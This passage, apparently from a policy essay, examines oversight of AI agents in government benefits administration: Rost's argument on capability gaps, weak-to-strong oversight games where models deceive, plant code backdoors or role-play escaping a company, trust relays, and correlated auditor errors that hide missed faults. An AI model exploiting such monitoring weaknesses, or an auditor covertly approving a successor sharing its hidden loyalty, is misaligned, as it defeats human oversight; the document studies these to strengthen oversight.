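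He calls his analysis preliminary. One weakness of the comparison is that judges can follow an engineer's explanation even though they know less about cars than she does, but they might not be able to follow an AI system's explanation at all.

### Overruling a more capable system

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government depend on the assumption that the people who govern and the people they govern have roughly comparable minds, which nobody had needed to state because it had always held. He tests what happens without that assumption by imagining a superintelligent AI system with legally limited powers in government.

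1. People control an institution only if they can judge its reasons or its results, and can overrule it.
2. Overruling it must not take abilities that they lack.
3. When a system is far more capable than its overseers, they cannot follow its reasons, and it may be able to shape the results by which they judge it.

The overseers would then keep the legal power to stop the system but would not know when to use it. Rost adds that separate safeguards would fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions poorly, but legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace her. All of these checks depend on someone outside the bank being able to judge its performance. If nobody can, published reasoning and hearings will not help much.

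Rost distinguishes two reasons people cannot follow a system. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consider a program's estimate of the risk that a defendant would reoffend, although its maker kept the method secret. Rost calls this "opacity". The program was a simple statistical model that any statistician could have checked if the company had disclosed it. He uses "incomprehensibility" only for reasoning that people could not follow even with full access to it. A legislature can fix opacity, but not incomprehensibility, by requiring disclosure.

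One objection to Rost is that he judges a superhuman system by democratic standards it could not possibly meet. He reasonably replies that existing institutions get mixed results by the same standards, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability, so the standards do not guarantee a bad result. But he calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual safeguards to work. His claim that oversight fails across a radical gap is therefore true partly by definition, and his argument does not show how close any present system is to that point.

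His second premise is still a useful test for a supervisor's powers. To suspend the housing agent, the caseworker only had to find out that 19 of the 20 tenants still lived at their addresses. She didn't need to understand how the agent worked, and wouldn't have needed to even if it had been far more intelligent. An agent that planned a country's housing for the next 20 years would fail the test, because its results would arrive too late and nobody could observe what a different plan would have achieved. An AI auditor as capable as the planning agent might understand the plan, but the commission could not then judge the auditor.

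### What four games show about weaker overseers

Researchers have begun to measure how well a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), language models played four games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tried to stop an opponent, the "Houdini".

The researchers took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote which. With a gap of 400 points between two models, people should prefer the stronger one about ten times out of eleven. The researchers recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini and estimated how skill at each game changes with general ability. They used these trends to calculate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap.

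| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one hidden killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two stronger models is arguing for the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that a stronger model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company in a role-played story | 9.4% |

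Debate looks by far the most successful, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The estimates also favor the overseer, because they assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Success generally falls further when the opponent is more than 400 points ahead.

These percentages are not forecasts for a housing department. The researchers told the models to deceive their overseers, but most of a benefits agent's mistakes will be unintended. A model that role-plays an escape may be unable to carry one out in practice, and popularity with users is only a rough measure of ability. The overseer also had to win within a few rounds, whereas a commission can reopen a case after six months, phone the tenant and check the bank's records. On the other hand, the hidden faults in Backdoor Code were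 often obvious to people, and a real agent that worked across several government offices would have many more places to hide a fault.

The games provide better evidence of how the task affects the overseer's chances. In Mafia and Wargames, extra ability helped the overseer more than the opponent, while in Backdoor Code it helped the opponent more. In Debate, more capable judges did better on most sets of questions, but more capable debaters gained little. Engels and colleagues conclude that people should choose oversight tasks that favour the overseer and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent.

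Government can make an AI agent's decisions easier to check by changing what it asks of the agent. Finding a mistake somewhere in 400 facts about a household is hard. If the law forbids the agent to stop a payment without attaching the document that proves the tenant has moved, an auditor or a caseworker has to check only that document. The agent might make worse use of the other 399 facts, but tenants would get a decision that somebody can check.

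### The trust relay

Agencies will replace their AI agents every few months, and each new one may be more capable than the auditor that checked the last. In *Rapid fire governance*, Fisher proposes what he calls a trust relay. People first build and audit an AI system by ordinary means. Once they trust it, it audits its successor, which audits the next. Fisher wants the relay to start while people still build AI systems themselves, because someone who has only an untrusted system cannot use it to check whether it is trustworthy.

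A relay, in which each AI system audits its successor, suits steady progress because each auditor faces a system only slightly better than itself. But every audit has to work. Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each audit, so the overall chance falls quickly as audits are added. If each audit has a 5 per cent chance of passing an untrustworthy successor, the chance that all of them have been sound falls below half after 14 audits. With three new models a year, that takes less than five years. An auditor with a secret loyalty could also approve a successor that shares it.

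Fisher proposes running several relays side by side, with independently built systems auditing one another. A single failure would then do little harm, because the other systems would catch it. If three auditors each miss 5 per cent of faults, and do so independently, all three will miss only one fault in 8,000. Rost also thinks that several systems checking one another might prevent a single failure from bringing everything down. Fisher considers it lucky that several organisations are already close to building very capable AI, but this helps only if their systems make different mistakes.

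### Auditors that make the same mistakes

AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially related ones, because it shared their mistakes.

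Statisticians express the loss as a number of effective votes. If *n* auditors' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, together they provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent auditors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time. No method of counting the votes helped much, and the best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better. Running more copies of one model helps even less. Ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026).

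Better models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two answers. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two auditors are each wrong in 8 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.64 per cent of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both will be wrong in about 5 per cent, so the second auditor will correct only three in eight of the first one's mistakes.

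Nobody has established what causes these correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found even higher correlations in older models' forecasts, suggests that they arise because companies train on much of the same internet text, refine their models in similar ways and use similar designs.

### How shared mistakes hide missed faults

A commission can compare two reviewers' lists to estimate how many faults they missed, but shared mistakes distort this estimate too. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), Petersen developed the method in 1896 to count fish, and Lincoln developed it separately in 1930 to count waterfowl. If auditor A finds *a* faults, auditor B finds *b*, and *m* faults appear on both lists, the estimated total number of faults, including those both auditors missed, is *ab*/*m*.

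Suppose the housing agent's files contain 100 real faults. Auditor A finds 80, auditor B finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The formula estimates the total as 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. Together the auditors have found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different faults, so the commission correctly concludes that 8 remain.

Now suppose that similar training makes A and B notice the same things, and that 57 faults are on both lists. Each auditor finds as many as before, but together they find only 83 and miss 17. The formula gives a total of 80 × 60 / 57, or about 84, so the commission believes it has missed only one.

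A correlation of 0.46 between the auditors is enough to produce an overlap of 57 faults. If the correlation were 0.56, the value Hossain and colleagues measured, 59 of B's 60 faults would also be on A's list. Finding faults in benefit files is a different task from choosing the better of two answers, so the real correlation could be higher or lower. The commission cannot tell from the two lists whether a large overlap means that few faults remain undetected or that both auditors miss the same kinds of fault.

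Adding auditors doesn't necessarily help. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) reports that software inspection needs at least four inspectors for a suitable estimate of this kind. But by the formula for effective votes, four AI auditors with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent auditors.

The commission can measure the overlap on files whose faults it already knows. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples for this, which the audit office can create by planting faults. If the office plants 100 faults and both auditors find the same 57, when independent auditors would have 48 in common, the commission's usual estimate is too low. This result applies only to the types of fault that the office thought to plant.

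For other types, people have to read files that both auditors passed. If staff looked only at what the software flags, as many agencies would naturally have them do, nobody would see the 17 missed faults. If the 100 faults were spread over 10,000 files, staff would need to read about 1,750 of the passed files at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. At ten minutes each, that would take about 290 hours. Once they have found one, they can look for others like it.

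### What to require of suppliers

When choosing a second auditor, a commission should buy the one that finds the most faults the first one missed, even if another product finds more in total. In the example, B finds 60 faults but adds only three to A's list. An auditor that finds 50, including ten that A missed, is more useful. Suppliers usually advertise accuracy, so the contract should require a test on the commission's own files that counts the faults both auditors miss.

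Hossain and colleagues' results suggest looking for auditors among less capable models, whose mistakes had little in common with those of the strongest ones. Adding five smaller models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the enlarged panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three best models alone. An auditor's job is to find faults, so a file should go to a person if either system flags it, without putting it to a vote. But if two auditors each wrongly flag 1 per cent of a million files a month, staff could receive up to 20,000 needless files, which would take more than 3,000 hours to review.

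The supplier should also disclose which underlying model it uses, who built it, and whether its developers trained it on the agent's output. A product with a different name may run on the same model. The auditor's model should come from a different company than the agent's, because Kim and colleagues found that models are lenient towards related models, but the commission should not treat this as proof of independence. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), standard training often produces similar models unless developers deliberately try to make them differ. A supplier that claims independence should have to explain what it did to achieve it.

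Each finding should cite the document that supports it, so that a caseworker can check it. The commission also needs to keep the exact version of the auditor that examined each file. Fisher would have AI auditors forget everything if they find nothing wrong, to protect the trade secrets of the companies they inspect. That may suit an audit of how a company trains its models, but for benefit decisions it would destroy the evidence the national audit office needs to recheck the commission's work.

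### What people should keep

People should decide what counts as a fault, because an AI auditor that decided this would set the standard for its own work. People should also choose the auditor and approve each successor in a trust relay, using tests whose answers they know independently.

An AI auditor can safely have a limited power to suspend an agent. If it finds a sudden rise in stopped payments at night, it could suspend that one action for 48 hours while tenants continue to receive their money. A false alarm does little harm, and the commission can lift the suspension in the morning. A named commissioner should decide whether to lift a suspension, give the agent new permissions or reject a tenant's complaint, because each of these can harm someone before anyone reviews it.

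Reserving a decision for a person achieves little if that person sees only the AI auditor's summary. People follow machines' advice in ways they don't notice, as the experiments on human review showed. Before lifting a suspension, the commissioner should have facts that neither AI system produced, such as what a caseworker learned by calling 20 tenants.

For some functions, no such facts exist. Rost suggests that any workable proposal may have to confine AI authority to areas where people can judge results. A commission can apply this limit before it approves an agent. Its members should write down, in words a tenant would understand, which results would make them stop the agent and how they would find out about those results. They could do this for housing benefit in an afternoon. If they cannot do it for another function, such as planning where a country will build for the next 20 years,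 the AI system should only advise, and the people who answer to parliament should decide.
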